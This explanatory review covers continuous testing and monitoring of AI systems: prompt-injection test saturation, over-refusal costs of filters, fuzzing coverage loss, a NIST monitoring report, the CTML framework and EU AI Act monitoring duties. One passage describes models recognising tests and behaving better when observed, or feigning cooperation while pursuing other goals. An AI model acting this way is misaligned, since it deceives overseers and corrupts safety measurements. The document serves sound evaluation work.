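Judging a defence requires measuring both how often attacks succeed and how often ordinary users have legitimate requests refused. Suppose a new filter cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 2% but raises the share of harmless requests refused from 1% to 3%. With 1,000 attacks and a million harmless requests a day, it would stop 80 more attacks and refuse 20,000 more harmless requests. That might be a good trade if each successful attack could empty a bank account, but a poor one if it could only make the chatbot swear.

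These measures can also mislead if people's bonuses or launches depend on them. Time to repair, for instance, will improve if engineers delay opening an incident until they know the solution. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people use it as a target. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easiest to get.

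### How test suites decay

A test suite is saturated when every new version passes almost all of it. A version that passes 200 out of 200 tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, so the suite cannot distinguish a version that fails once in 100 uses from one that fails once in 10,000. OpenAI's connector test for prompt injection has reached this point. A saturated test still belongs in the regression suite, where a sudden failure would be informative, but the team needs harder tests to measure progress.

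A test suite can look saturated while the weakness remains if engineers train the model on every stored failure, because the model may learn those examples without learning to handle similar ones. Gemini 2.5, for example, resisted most of Google's stored injections but not the best new ones. To check for this, a team can split its failures into two halves before any repair begins, train on one and keep the other hidden. If the system then passes 95% of the training half but only 60% of the hidden half, it has mostly learned the examples. The hidden half also becomes less reliable if the team keeps choosing the version that scores best on it, because this gradually fits the system to those tests too.

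A third problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that some models have done so, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently after deployment. They also cite a concern that a model might appear cooperative when observed and pursue other goals when it is unlikely to be caught. They do not measure how common either behaviour is.

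Running more tests would not correct the error that arises when a model behaves better in tests it recognises. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in them, but otherwise fails 1% of the time. The measured failure rate would be 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate, whether the developer ran a thousand tests or a million. Tests built from real conversations, with no label that the model can see, should be harder to recognise. The developer can also compare failure rates in tests and in live use for the same kind of request. A large gap would be a warning that the model may be recognising the tests, though differences between the users could also cause it.

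Tests can also stop reaching parts of the system they are meant to check. In 2024, a security review of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, found that its developers had drastically reduced the amount of code their fuzzing reached and had not noticed because the fuzzer kept running.

Görz and colleagues studied how often harnesses lose coverage, using 9,609 harness versions from 342 OSS-Fuzz projects. Most kept reaching about the same share of the code for years, but about 5% had lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. Often the software had gained features or input checks that the old harness could not get past. In other cases, a change to the build process had left some tests out. The researchers worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to add measurements that reveal such losses.

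AI developers have no equally good measure of coverage, because a test that runs all of a model's code may still explore very little of its behaviour. They can at least check that each test reached the current version, with the intended tools and instructions, and that the model produced an answer for the grader to judge. Otherwise, a test that returned an unnoticed error message can count as one in which the model did nothing harmful.

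### What practitioners find difficult

Developers have little official guidance on how to run a continuous testing programme. Report AI 800-4 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by Rao and colleagues, mainly describes what makes monitoring hard. One of its three online workshops in April and May 2025 had 33 federal specialists, another had 26 people from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 participants. That makes 216 in total, but the report also gives a total of more than 250.

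Staff began with 23 papers and expanded the review to 87 by following citations and asking participants for suggestions. They drafted categories of monitoring with some help from three language models, revised the categories after participants commented, and had two reviewers sort the statements. The table lists the six categories and some difficulties in each.

| Category | Question | Difficulties |
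|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Drift is hard to detect, and correct answers to compare with are scarce |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Developers know little about who is using it and why |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave deceptively |
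| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Rules change and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Measures of benefit are undeveloped, and harm may be spread thinly over thousands of people |

Other barriers affected every category. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, and were often unsure what to do when they found an anomaly. Monitoring costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire. One participant complained that approval for a simple field study could take months. Automatic surveys are biased because people tend to ignore them unless they are unhappy.

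Companies also have reasons to keep what they learn to themselves, such as trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should therefore collect and connect more data on how people use AI and what goes wrong. A regulator with reports from many companies could notice a pattern in failures that each company has seen only once.

Open questions include who should monitor a system, who should fix the problems, how to balance automated and human testing, and how outsiders can test continuously when their evaluations are often one-off events. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Rao and colleagues do not answer this, or say what should trigger a new evaluation and when a developer can stop. The cadence formula can help with some of these timing questions, but only for faults whose d the developer can estimate.

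The report is a useful list of problems, but it cannot show which matter most. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. These differences may reflect a neglected area of research, or just who attended and which papers the staff collected.

### An attempt to automate the cycle

In *CTML*, Ahmed (2026) proposes a framework for continuous testing in machine learning. It consists of a registry that stores the tests and their versions, a runner that carries them out, a database that keeps the results, and connections to the software that developers already use for building and monitoring. Tests can run when a programmer changes the code, when a model is retrained on new data, and while the system is in use. They cover data quality, drift, model quality, and the pipeline around the model. A bad result can raise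 an alert, start retraining or trigger a rollback.

This design covers much of the cycle, and keeping the full history of results would help engineers work out when a fault began. There is little evidence that it works, however. Ahmed tested it with a model that predicts breakdowns, using 10,000 artificial records of industrial equipment, about 15% of them labelled as failures. He deleted about 10% of the values in two columns. In a separate copy of the data, he raised the average temperature by 10°C and added an error to a sensor. The framework flagged the missing values and both shifts. On the shifted data, the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%.

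Because Ahmed introduced these large faults himself and chose tests suited to them, the result mostly shows that the software runs. He reports no false-alarm rate, no trial with subtle faults and no measured comparison with other tools. The framework is also supposed to include adversarial tests, but its only robustness results come from tests with random noise.

The choice of measure is a more basic problem. Ahmed sets the minimum acceptable accuracy at 85%, but if 15% of the records are failures, a model that always predicts "no failure" would score about that without catching any breakdowns. The baseline figures are also hard to reconcile. With 15% failures, the reported precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.85 imply an accuracy of about 96%, unless Ahmed averaged precision and recall over both classes or the test set had an unusual proportion of failures.

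After detecting the shifts, the framework recommended retraining the model. Retraining could be reasonable if the weather had changed, but if a sensor had lost its calibration, the engineer should repair it. Ahmed's simulated data could represent either case, and a test that compares distributions cannot distinguish them.

Ahmed acknowledges that the framework still needs trials with real data, in other fields and at a larger scale, and that it does not account for the cost of testing. For now, it is a reasonable plan for organising tests of conventional prediction models, but a team that runs a chatbot or an agent would still have to supply the hardest parts, including the attacks, simulated users and graders.

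### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this work a legal duty. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. But an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk rules just before they were due to apply.

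| Rules | New or continuing date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models, including reporting and systemic-risk duties | Not delayed |
| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2028 |

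These dates come from National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment itself, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes them in its opening recitals to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

It is less clear whether the monitoring duties moved with the rest. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new dates for stand-alone systems as applying to "Chapter III obligations", but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in many regulated products. But Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in Chapter III, so a provider could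 argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor until that definition applies. A cautious provider would start monitoring now, especially since it will need a record of normal performance for later comparison.

The amendment also means that providers no longer have to follow a European Commission template for their monitoring plans, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). This saves paperwork and lets a hospital supplier and a recruitment firm measure different things. But it may make their plans harder for regulators to compare, and it leaves providers without the kind of standard that participants in Rao and colleagues' study wanted.

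The ban on intimate images comes closer to requiring continuous adversarial testing. Under its recitals, it covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images, even if the provider did not intend this. Providers should also correct misuse that they observe or others report, including ways around the safeguards. The safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk, and a provider probably could not demonstrate that without repeatedly attacking its own system.

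For other high-risk systems, the delay may have a lasting effect. In April 2026, before the amendment passed, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) pointed out that the rules do not cover systems already on the market by the new dates unless their providers significantly modify them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply in 2030 anyway. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes. An exempt hiring system could also start to fail because of input drift, when its applicants change, and it would stay exempt because its provider had modified nothing.
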